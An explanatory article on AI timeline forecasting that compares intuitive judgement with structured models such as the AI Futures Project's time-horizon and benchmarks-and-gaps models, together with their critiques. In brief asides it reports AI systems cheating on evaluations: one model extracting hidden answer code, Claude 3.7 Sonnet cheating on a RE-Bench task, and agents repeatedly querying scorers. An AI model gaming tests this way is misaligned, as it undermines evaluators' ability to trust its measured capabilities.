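# Model-based and intuitive forecasting of AI timelines: what a structured model captures and what it misses

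## Two ways to forecast when something will happen

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing all the programming at a company that develops it. Some forecasters weigh the evidence in their heads and name a date or a probability. Others write down assumptions and equations and compute the date from them. The two methods can give different answers, and forecasters disagree about how much to trust each.

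One forecasting question is when AI will do all the coding at a leading AI company. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, calls this milestone the automated coder. It is reached when the company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, has forecast the milestone both by intuition and with a structured model. In December 2025 he wrote that it intuitively seemed no more than five years away, and he pointed to how far AI had come in the previous five. This is unaided judgement, also called intuitive forecasting, because he weighed considerations without an explicit calculation. Such a judgement may draw on a great deal of knowledge, but the forecaster doesn't write down how that knowledge leads to the date.

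In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published a calculation short enough to do by hand. It runs on coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the calculation tracks the excess over 1 and assumes that this excess doubles at a steady rate. If U₀ is the uplift today, U₁ the uplift at the milestone and D the doubling time, the wait is

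D × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the automated coder milestone, and a doubling time of 5 months for the excess over 1. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the automated coder at about May 2028.

A timeline model is an explicit set of assumptions and equations that turns stated inputs into a date or, more usually, a probability distribution over dates. The inputs are its parameters, which a modeller may have measured or guessed. Its structure is the set of quantities it contains and the equations that connect them. Someone could accept all three of Kokotajlo's numbers and still reject May 2028, because the assumption of steady doubling is part of the structure. The group's full model instead lets the doubling time shorten as AI takes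 over a larger share of coding tasks.

### Time horizon

Earlier models from the same group started from a different quantity, the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures it by timing skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then giving the same tasks to an AI system. The system succeeds less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results. The time horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time for a stricter standard. Task length means how long the task takes a person, so a system with a one-hour time horizon may finish an hour-long task in minutes.

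*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and about every three and a half months from 2024 on, though few data points supported the faster rate. A modeller can extend this trend until it reaches the horizon an AI would need to do all of a company's coding. Lifland's median estimate of that horizon was 10 years of human work, while Jurkovic's was a month and a half. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues preferred to use coding uplift, partly because the required horizon is so hard to estimate, and they doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponds to the milestone.

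The measurement also has problems. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues more broadly that tests favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, and that records of work inside OpenAI and Google show AI coping with much shorter tasks when the work is messy. Naam's data leave out Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures, but his argument still matters for the coding question because a company's coding staff do messy work.

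### From parameters to a distribution over dates

Forecasters can show how unsure they are by giving a probability distribution over the possible years instead of a single date. The median of the distribution is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The 80% interval leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability.

In April 2025 Lifland's time-horizon model gave a median of 2027, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039, for the superhuman coder. This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, far faster and more cheaply, which is a somewhat higher bar than the automated coder. The interval extends two years before the median and twelve years after it. This skew is normal because the event cannot happen in the past but could be delayed indefinitely. The AI Futures Project adds that it expects computing power and research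 staff to grow more slowly later on, which spreads the remaining uncertainty over more years.

Modellers usually obtain the distribution by Monte Carlo simulation. They give each parameter a range instead of a single value. A computer draws a random value from each range, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this many thousands of times. The dates form the distribution. Half of them fall before the median, and a tenth fall before the lower end of the 80% interval.

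The time-horizon model of Lifland and Jurkovic shows what one draw involves. Their 80% range for the doubling time ran from 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland's range for the required time horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years. Chance also settled part of the structure: in 45% of his runs the doubling time stayed constant, in another 45% each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and in the remaining 10% each took 10% more. Suppose two draws both come out at the central values, a first doubling of 4.5 months and a required horizon of 10 years, or 20,000 working hours. Getting there from 15 minutes takes a little over 16 doublings. At a constant pace that is 73 months from March 2025, which ends in spring 2031. With shrinking doublings it is 37 months, which ends in spring 2028. (The model then makes further corrections, for cost and for AI's own help with research.)

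Simulation uses the model's equations to turn the modellers' uncertainty about the inputs into a range of dates. It adds no knowledge about AI, so if the modellers set their input ranges too narrowly, the range of dates will be too narrow.

The distribution a model produces is the within-model forecast. The all-things-considered forecast is what the forecaster believes after allowing for everything else, and the two can differ widely. Lifland's second model in April 2025, which divided the remaining distance into named gaps in ability, gave a median of 2028. His all-things-considered median was 2030, with an interval from 2026 to beyond 2050, because he also considered influences outside both models, such as geopolitics and the wider economy. In August 2026, Kokotajlo moved his model's date for the automated coder by only one month.

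### A scale with two ends

Most real forecasts combine calculation and judgement. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. To estimate present coding uplift, for example, Kokotajlo weighed conflicting evidence in the same way that a forecaster without a model weighs evidence about the date itself. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic had an average of 4. Kokotajlo chose 2. He also lengthened the doubling time beyond what the surveys implied, partly out of respect for the opinions of two other researchers.

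A forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* is near the middle of the scale. The long-run trend implied that the best 50% time horizon would be somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026. The forecaster raised this to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster than the long-run rate. At the far end of the scale, people who use no model still tend to rely on some regularity. Good unaided forecasters often start with a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before, and then adjust it.

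Forecasters can take either the inside or the outside view, with or without a model. The inside view reasons from the details of the case, such as what current systems cannot yet do and how quickly companies are adding computing power. The outside view looks at how similar cases turned out. The coding-uplift model takes mostly the inside view. Laplace's rule of succession is a model that takes the outside view in an extreme form. It says that if something has failed to happen in each of *n* years, the chance that it happens in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). Starting the count in 1956, when AI research began as a field, gives roughly a 1.4% chance for the coming year and 12% for the coming ten. The only fact about AI used in this calculation is the length of the wait so far. Without a model, one person might take the inside view by asking whether today's systems can learn on the job as an employee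 does, while another might take the outside view by recalling that earlier fast-growing technology industries all eventually levelled off.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on for other percentages. When they forecast dates, eight in ten of their 80% intervals should contain the true date. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

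The Brier score also rewards forecasters for giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

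In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. If it happens, his new forecast will get a Brier score of about 0.49 and his old one 0.72, where lower is better. If it does not, they will score 0.09 and 0.02. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of who forecasts well, since the better-informed forecaster can easily get the worse score on one question. Separating skill from luck takes many questions with known answers, and a forecast about 2028 has no answer yet. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are also conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, nobody will be able to score those forecasts directly.

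### What a model is supposed to add

People who build timeline models claim several advantages for them, all of which need testing.

The most obvious advantage of a structured model is transparency. Readers can see each assumption, and on the AI Futures Project's website they can replace the authors' values with their own. However, the inputs may be less open than the equations. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The biggest reason was a METR report that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence from that report. Outsiders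 therefore cannot check the figure that most influenced the forecast.

A model is also consistent, in that the same inputs always give the same result. Unaided judgements are less consistent. Greenblatt called his own guesses unstable, and a commenter on the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then withdrew that description after more thought. But a model's consistency doesn't extend to the choice of inputs. In the same update, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because a new AI model had impressed him.

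Another claim for structured models is that they show where forecasters disagree. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while the AI Futures Project thought it likely. Their disagreement can't be traced to a particular parameter. Lifland and Jurkovic, by contrast, could see that their estimates of the time horizon a superhuman coder needs differed by a factor of 80, and could argue about that.

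A structured model should also be easier to update. To account for the METR report, Lifland and colleagues kept their existing model, discarded every simulated run in which AI did not speed up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and took the new median from the remaining runs, which was February 2027 for the automated researcher. The procedure is quick, but in this case it relied on unlikely runs. Even under the most aggressive of the group's August distributions, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance.

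Finally, a model can show which inputs matter. In the hand calculation for the automated coder, raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, delays the milestone by about three and a half months. Cutting the doubling time from 5 months to 3.5 brings it forward by six months. Lowering today's uplift from 2 to 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as something like a lower bound, delays it by almost two years. Today's uplift moves the date most of the three, so the best place to start improving this model's forecast is measuring how much AI helps engineers now.

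The main objection to models is that they treat any factor they leave out as having no effect. The hand calculation has no term for a shortage of training data, which Lifland expects would push the date back a little. It also has no term for Halstead's worry that poor judgement or unreliable aims in AI systems could become what holds coding back, which would make the past growth of uplift a poor guide. An unaided forecaster can give such possibilities some weight without knowing how to write an equation for them. But the forecaster can also forget them, and there is no written list of terms where someone else might notice the omission.

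## The time to a superhuman coder, broken into gaps

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic published the benchmarks-and-gaps model alongside the scenario *AI 2027*. A forecaster using the model first estimates when AI will match the best people on a test of AI research engineering. The forecaster then lists the abilities such an AI would still lack, estimates how long each would take to arrive, and adds the times together. The list ends with a row for unforeseen difficulties. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, filled in the same list with its own numbers.

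The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025, so its dates are no longer anyone's current forecast. The model is still useful to study because three sets of estimates for the same list of gaps show where forecasters disagree, and because critics looked for what the list left out.

### The test at the start

The test is RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, such as making low-level code run faster or fine-tuning a small language model to answer questions. A program scores each solution on a continuous scale. Human professionals had a median score of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In April 2025 the best AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best one.

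Lifland and Jurkovic dropped two of the seven tasks, one because a model could do well on it by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They counted the benchmark as "saturated" once an AI averaged 1.5 on the remaining five. That score is better than about 95% of the human attempts and roughly what they thought the best person would average.

To forecast the date of saturation, the forecasters fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to past record scores, with a ceiling of about 2.0. The curve crosses 1.5 during 2026. The physicist and blogger titotal read the code and found that the simulation never uses this curve (*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, 2025). It draws the saturation date from ranges that the forecasters chose themselves. The 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and FutureSearch, and from August 2025 to November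 2026 for Jurkovic. They chose these ranges by looking at the curve and then adjusting for other things, such as the lack of any new record in the first quarter of 2025.

The curve also depends on a guess about its ceiling. titotal pointed out that if the forecasters had set the ceiling at 1.4 instead of 2.0, the curve would never have reached 1.5. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that a modeller should set the ceiling at the best score they believe possible, and that adjusting a fitted trend by judgement is good practice. They also agreed that the model could perhaps do without RE-Bench, which was partly left over from a version they built before METR published its work on time horizons.

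### Seven gaps

An AI that saturates RE-Bench can do self-contained tasks that take a skilled person about eight hours and involve changing a few hundred lines of code, while a program scores its progress. But a superhuman coder has to be able to do every coding task at a leading AI company. METR's paper on RE-Bench had listed four differences between the benchmark's tasks and real AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic added specialization, cost, and the row for everything else.

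Each gap has a milestone that shows an AI has crossed it. Every milestone includes all the earlier ones and adds a new difficulty, so an AI must cross the gaps in order and no gap can be negative. Gap sizes are in months of AI progress at the 2024 pace. Each table entry is a median followed by an 80% interval.

| Gap | What the AI can do once it has crossed the gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
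|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish coding projects of about a month, with clear instructions and automatic tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Do the same in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | Do the same from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
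| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that work together | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialization | Work on the exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | Run as 30 times more agents than there are engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other task difficulty gaps | Everything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |

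The forecasters had reasonable data for time horizon and for cost and speed, but said they estimated the other rows much less rigorously. For the time horizon gap, Lifland guessed that an AI at saturation would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 2.7 hours, that the milestone required the same success rate on tasks of about 90 hours, and that the time horizon would by then be doubling every three months. Going from 2.7 to 90 hours takes about five doublings, or 15 months. The simulation draws all three numbers from wide ranges and gives a median of 18 months.

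Lifland required a ten-year horizon in his time-horizon model because that one number had to account for messy instructions, huge codebases and every other difference between the test tasks and the real job. The benchmarks-and-gaps model has separate rows for those differences, so a horizon of a little over two weeks of work was enough. He also trusted that model more because it treats them separately.

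For each of the other six rows, the forecaster gives an 80% interval and the simulation draws from a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Its median is the geometric mean of the interval's two ends, √(low × high), which can differ from the estimate the forecaster's reasoning supports. For the feedback gap, Jurkovic estimated that losing the chance to pick the best of several attempts would set an AI back 4 to 8 months, and that this was about a third of the gap. That implies a gap of 12 to 24 months, but he expected an AI that could already do very long projects to have covered about half of it, leaving 6 to 12 months. As a check, he looked at how far AI systems lagged on the messier tasks in METR's data, and found a lag of 15 months for short tasks and 7 for long ones.

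But his median was 3 months, below all of those figures. He set the low end of his interval at half a month because training on easily checked work might carry over well to other work. With a low end of two months and the same high end of 18, his median would have been 6 months.

### Why the medians do not add up to the total

The medians in the table add up to about 42 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. Newman gives the same totals in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), but warns that adding medians in this way is probably invalid. It is invalid, because the distributions are so lopsided.

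In Lifland's row for cost and speed, the 80% interval is 1 to 48 months, so the median is √(1 × 48), or 6.9 months. The standard deviation on the logarithmic scale, σ, is ln(48) divided by 2.56, the width of an 80% interval in standard deviations, which gives 1.51. The mean of a lognormal is its median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), which here is 3.1, so the mean is about 22 months. It is so far above the median because the draws in the upper tail are very long. For Lifland's six lognormal gaps together, the medians add up to 24.5 months and the means to 68.

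The mean of a total is always the sum of the means. The median of a total usually lies somewhere between the sum of the medians and the sum of the means, and where it lies depends on whether the gaps tend to be long or short together. If Lifland's six gaps were independent, about half of all simulated runs would contain at least one gap above the top of its 80% interval, and a single such gap can be longer than all the others combined. The median total would be more than 40 months. If the gaps were perfectly correlated, all six would fall at the same percentile in every run, and the median total would be exactly 24.5 months, the sum of the medians.

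Lifland and Jurkovic chose a correlation of 0.7, reasoning that the difficulties of the abilities are probably related. For example, an advance that lets AI plan long projects well should also help it handle large codebases and vague instructions. With that correlation, the median total for the six gaps is roughly 30 months.

The correlation matters even more for the earliest dates, because an AI can reach the milestone quickly only if all the gaps are short. The chance that all six fall in the lowest tenth of their ranges is one in a million if the gaps are independent and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. In that one-in-ten case, Lifland's six gaps would take 4.3 months or less. So part of the model's probability for 2026 and 2027 came from setting the correlation to 0.7, a choice for which the forecasters gave a reason but no data.

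### From months of progress to a date

The total counts the months from when an AI saturates RE-Bench to a superhuman coder, assuming progress continues at its 2024 pace. That pace includes the year's growth in computing power as well as in software. The forecasters expected the pace to change along the way, so even a correct total would not give the wait in calendar months.

They assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power. AI assistance speeds up only the half that comes from algorithms. At saturation that half would be running 5% to 60% faster than in 2024. By the time of the superhuman coder it would be running 8.5 times as fast in Lifland's median estimate and 5.5 times in Jurkovic's. In between, the speed rises exponentially with the share of the total gap that AI has already crossed. If G is the total gap in months, g the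 part crossed so far, a₀ the algorithmic speed at the start and a₁ the speed at the end, then

a(g) = a₀ × (a₁ / a₀)^(g/G), and the overall pace is (1 + a(g)) / 2.

The wait is the integral of 1/(overall pace) from g = 0 to g = G. With Lifland's values of about 1.17 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the overall pace rises from 1.1 to nearly 5 times the 2024 pace, and the wait falls from his 42 months to about 22.

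The simulation makes two further corrections. First, if no superhuman coder has arrived by about 2028, the human contribution to progress slows by half as the research workforce grows less quickly, and from 2029 the growth in computing power slows by half too. Second, the forecast is about an AI company's internal systems, while RE-Bench scores come from released models. Lifland and Jurkovic thought internal systems would be between a week and six months ahead, with a median of 1.2 months, so they subtracted this lead from the forecast time.

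According to titotal's reading of the code, Lifland's median time to saturation was about 1.8 years, which leads to early 2027. Adding 22 months and subtracting one gives a rough date of late 2028, and the median from his full simulation was December 2028. The match is partly luck, because the hand calculation uses medians throughout and ignores the slowdown. Jurkovic's simulated median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032.

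When titotal ran Lifland's version without any speed-up from AI, the median moved back by four years, a larger effect than any single row of the table has on Lifland's date. The speed-up was a forecast of how useful unfinished systems would be to researchers, yet the published document discussed it much less than it discussed the gaps.

### Where the forecasters disagree

Lifland and FutureSearch used the same forecast for RE-Bench, so most of the difference between their medians must come from their forecasts of what happens after saturation. In *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast* (2025), Schwarz of FutureSearch compared his team's medians, row by row, with the average of Lifland's and Jurkovic's, and found four rows where the difference mattered.

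The largest difference, 14 months, was over working without feedback. Lifland thought that an AI able to finish month-long projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback, because long projects contain many stretches with no test of whether it is on course. FutureSearch was less willing to assume this. In the RE-Bench experiments, AI agents used the scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about 3 times for human experts, and much of the agents' success came from adjusting starting settings until the score rose. An agent at a real company would also have to weigh the vague and changing wishes of many people. Schwarz also argued that if a task takes a person six months, human researchers may need about as long to produce a training example of it or to check an AI's attempt, so developing an AI for such tasks can hardly take much less than six months.

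Difficulties nobody had named accounted for another 10 months, and engineering complexity for 8. Lifland had treated larger codebases as a continuation of the time horizon trend. He counted the step up as about two doublings at three months each, then halved the result because nothing else about the task was getting harder. FutureSearch thought that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 was a different kind of work from making smaller changes, so extrapolating from those would not be very reliable. It also thought that training for this work might require artificial examples of good large changes, which would take a long time to get right.

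titotal found a separate fault in Lifland's figure. The model already has the time horizon doubling every three months at the moment of saturation, and in many runs the doublings get shorter after that, so three months is too long for a gap that comes later. Correcting it would have made Lifland's gap smaller and moved him further away from FutureSearch.

The last 7 months of the forecast came from cost and speed. Epoch AI, a research institute, had found that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling about fiftyfold a year, and Lifland also expected AI systems to need fewer words of output for the same task over time. FutureSearch expected prices to fall closer to tenfold a year. A thirtyfold fall in cost takes about 10 months at Epoch's rate and about 18 months at FutureSearch's.

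These four rows add up to 39 months, slightly more than the total difference of 37, because FutureSearch's estimate of the time horizon gap was about four months shorter than the others'. Part of the disagreement is about how fast prices fall, which anyone can keep measuring. The largest part is about whether skill at long, well-specified projects carries over to vague ones.

The list may also make the disagreement look more specific than it was. FutureSearch gave a higher median than both other forecasters in all six rows after time horizon. It may have made six separate judgements, or it may have applied a general expectation of slower progress to every row. In relative terms, the three forecasts were closest on the time horizon gap, where everyone could start from METR's measurements, and on parallel projects, which all three thought small. They differed most where there was nothing to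 measure. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that no existing benchmark could show when an AI had crossed the later gaps. For titotal, this was the main problem with the gap estimates, because nobody can check guesses about abilities that no system yet has.

### The row for everything else

The seventh row, "other task difficulty gaps", is a catch-all whose stated purpose was to account for unknown unknowns. Lifland assigned it 5.5 months (13% of his total), Jurkovic 3 months (9% of his) and FutureSearch 14.7 months (20% of its total).

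None of the forecasters published an argument for the size of the catch-all gap. Lifland and Jurkovic gave only numbers, and FutureSearch's published rationale repeats its rationale for the feedback gap word for word. Schwarz later named communication between agents as a leading candidate for what the row might contain. Even when people have chosen the project, such as speeding up one piece of code, a team of agents must decide which approach to try first, who does which part and how to put the parts together. This difficulty could now have its own row, but the catch-all would still have to cover whatever remained.

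One way to justify a size for the catch-all is to look at how much the list of gaps grew when people last worked on it. In Lifland's estimates, METR's four gaps add up to 28.4 months, and the two that he and Jurkovic added bring 8.6 more, an increase of 30%. If another round of searching added the same proportion, the catch-all would need about 11 months, twice what Lifland gave it. This is weak evidence because it rests on a single round. Also, most of the 8.6 months is for cost and speed, which METR had no reason to list because that gap comes from the definition of a superhuman coder. The same calculation with specialization alone would give only about two months. But readers can at least dispute a calculation like this, and a better version would count what each of several earlier lists of obstacles had left out.

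The size of the row also affects the date less than it appears to, because the model divides the time for unknown difficulties by the same speed-up as for known ones. Deleting Lifland's 5.5 months from the hand calculation above would bring the superhuman coder forward by less than three months. The row can therefore represent an unforeseen problem that AI helps to solve, but it can't properly represent a delay that AI does nothing to shorten, such as having to wait months to learn whether a large software project succeeded. Its upper range is also limited, since Lifland's interval gives only a 10% chance that everything unnamed adds up to more than 30 months at the 2024 pace.

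### Gaps that critics found missing

One critic argued that forecasting by listing gaps has a poor record because people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires. In the critic's account, people name a few gaps, AI systems cross them, and people then notice more. Lifland partly agreed. He thought it had usually been easier to see that solving earlier benchmarks would fall far short of human-level work. But he accepted that people had once expected a machine that could play chess to be generally intelligent, and that forecasters should keep such mistakes in mind.

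*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* raises a related worry, that AI systems score at the level of experts on many tests but are less useful in practice than their scores suggest. Newman thought this might reflect "as-yet-poorly-characterized chasms". He also invoked Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even when one allows for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo accepted that a forecast made by something like planning is probably too optimistic, as plans usually are. Lifland answered that the gap model was an attempt to measure the chasms. He added that over three years his median for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, had moved from around 2060 to about 2031, so allowing more time for delays would have made his older forecast worse.

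That history is a fair reason not to add years automatically, but it is little evidence of whether this list was complete. Lifland had underestimated benchmark scores, among other things, and in his notes on the feedback gap he wrote that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him while its effect on real work had been smaller than he would have expected. A forecaster can be too pessimistic about tests and still leave out obstacles between the tests and real work. In his follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), Newman similarly suggested that recent progress had been fast and had also revealed more of the details that stand between AI and human-level work, though he called this an intuition for which he had no real evidence.

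The first critic also objected that the list had no row for producing new ideas, which people often cite as the main thing language models lack. Lifland replied that a superhuman coder doesn't need this ability much, that AI systems already have it to some extent, and that he saw no clear reason for it to lag far behind the others. The milestone's definition supports his first point, since it covers carrying out experiments and leaves the choice of experiments to people. In practice, though, coding is hard to separate from producing new ideas. A programmer asked to speed up slow code from a vague description, with no tests, must often think of an approach that nobody has suggested. If AI systems are weak at this, the forecasters would have had to account for it in the model with a longer feedback gap or a larger catch-all.

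### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, the objection in the title of Newman's essay, concerns the speed-up that turns 42 months into 22. Under this law from computer engineering, if a share *f* of a job continues at its old speed, the whole job can go at most 1/*f* times faster, however fast the rest becomes. Newman gave the example of AI research made up of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is of little help with ten of them, which together make up at least 1% of the work, research as a whole can speed up at most a hundredfold. *AI 2027* forecast speed-ups of up to 2,000 times by the time of superintelligence.

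Greenblatt answered that the milestones already allow for this. A superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone than the superhuman coder, must be at least as good as the best people at everything their work involves, including whatever would otherwise hold it up. It also runs 30 times faster. Even if it were no better than a person at the ten difficult activities, it would do them 30 times as fast, and the limit would rise from 100 to 3,000. In the follow-up, Newman withdrew the original form of his objection because he had read the milestones too narrowly. But he wrote that if an AI must handle every part of the work to count, it may take longer to arrive, and he now saw the rate of progress on messy, hard-to-check tasks as one of the main open questions. FutureSearch had reached a similar conclusion in allowing 14 extra months for the feedback gap.

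Greenblatt's answer works for systems that have reached a milestone covering all of AI research, but the gap model relies on speed-ups before that point. Between saturating RE-Bench and becoming a superhuman coder, an AI by definition still lacks some of the abilities in the table, so people must do those parts of the work at human speed. Greenblatt acknowledged that uneven abilities could hold back the speed-up at the superhuman coder stage, though he doubted this would change the outcome much.

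Even the superhuman coder automates only coding. For instant coding alone to make algorithmic progress 8.5 times faster, everything else would have to make up less than 12% of the work. *AI 2027* addressed this too, arguing that AI could also improve the choice of experiments, so that researchers learn more from each one. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to judge which experiments are worth running at least as well as the median researcher at a leading company. Newman thought AI would gain this ability well after the ability to carry out experiments, but Lifland disagreed.

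In the hand calculation, if algorithmic progress at the end were only twice as fast as in 2024, instead of 8.5 times as fast, Lifland's 42 months of progress would take about 34 calendar months instead of 22. The superhuman coder would arrive about a year later with the same list of gaps.

The model's later history supports this version of the objection. In May 2025, after comments from a reader, Lifland revised the model, and his median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest single change, which accounted for about eight months of the shift, was a better treatment of diminishing returns, where each further increase in research effort adds less progress than the one before. In December 2025, AI Futures (2025) published the successor, the *AI Futures Model*, which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* models had. The group attributed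 much of the difference to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

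## What inspection of timeline models has found

The AI Futures Project could identify which changes had moved its forecast dates because its models are code. Anyone can read the code, rerun it with different inputs, or rebuild the model in a simpler form, and several people have done so since April 2025. Most started with the time-horizon-extension model, the simpler of the group's two April 2025 models.

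### A curve that reaches infinity

In some runs of that model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic described this rule in words and did not write out the curve it produces, so titotal derived the equation. Suppose the time horizon starts at H₀, the first doubling takes T₀, and each later doubling is shorter by a fraction α. The first n doublings then take

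t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α.

Solving for n gives the number of doublings completed by time t, which is ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α). By then the horizon has grown by a factor of 2ⁿ, so

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)).

The exponent is negative because ln(1 − α) is negative. As t approaches T₀/α, the expression in brackets shrinks to zero and the horizon goes to infinity. With the model's central values, a first doubling of 4.5 months and an α of 0.1, this happens after 45 months, in December 2028. After that date the equation has no meaningful answer, and when titotal calculated the time horizon for 2030, the result was a complex number.

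The date when the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the required one. The table shows how many months it takes to get from 15 minutes to various horizons, before the model's corrections for cost and for AI's help with research.

| Required time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic's estimate) | 45 | 29 |
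| 10 years (Lifland's estimate) | 73 | 37 |
| 1,000 years | 103 | 41 |
| 1 trillion years | 238 | 45 |

The difference between Jurkovic's and Lifland's estimates is worth 28 months if the doubling time stays constant, but only 8 months if it shrinks.

A Reddit user lowered the model's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035. The median moved because the change adds 36 doublings, which take more than 13 years at a constant pace. If each doubling takes less time than the last, they delay a ten-year horizon by only eight months.

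Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), arguing that the length of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Under that rule, an AI that started at 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, which lowered the starting horizon without lengthening the first doubling.

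The simulation drew the first doubling time from a range but fixed α at 10% in every run with shrinking doublings. With an α of 5%, a ten-year horizon takes 51 months to reach, and with 15% it takes 28. Cutting the required horizon from ten years to five saves just one month. The modellers had given the required horizon a very wide range even though it hardly mattered in these runs, while fixing α, which could move the date by almost two years. Changing one input at a time to see how far the result moves is called sensitivity analysis, and it is the easiest audit for an outsider to do. Lifland gave α a range when he revised the model in May 2025.

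Someone can run the code without noticing such things. *The practical value of flawed models* recounts trying the simulation and setting the probability of the shrinking-doublings curve to about zero because it looked suspicious, but not seeing how strange the curve was until titotal worked through it.

### Choosing a curve without enough data

METR's data cannot determine which curve is right. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points, and they fitted equally well. One was the curve above with an α of 8.4%, which reaches infinity by 2030. The other also speeds up, but it gives a time horizon of only a few months in 2030. titotal then drew six more curves that would be defensible given a plausible reason to dismiss some of the data. Their forecasts for the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

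The claim that each doubling takes less time than the last therefore has to rest on argument. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued for it by pointing out that companies now release models sooner after training them than they used to. titotal showed that this counts against the claim. If companies took longer to release older models, those models reached their abilities earlier than the data suggest, and progress has been slower than it looks. Lifland withdrew the argument.

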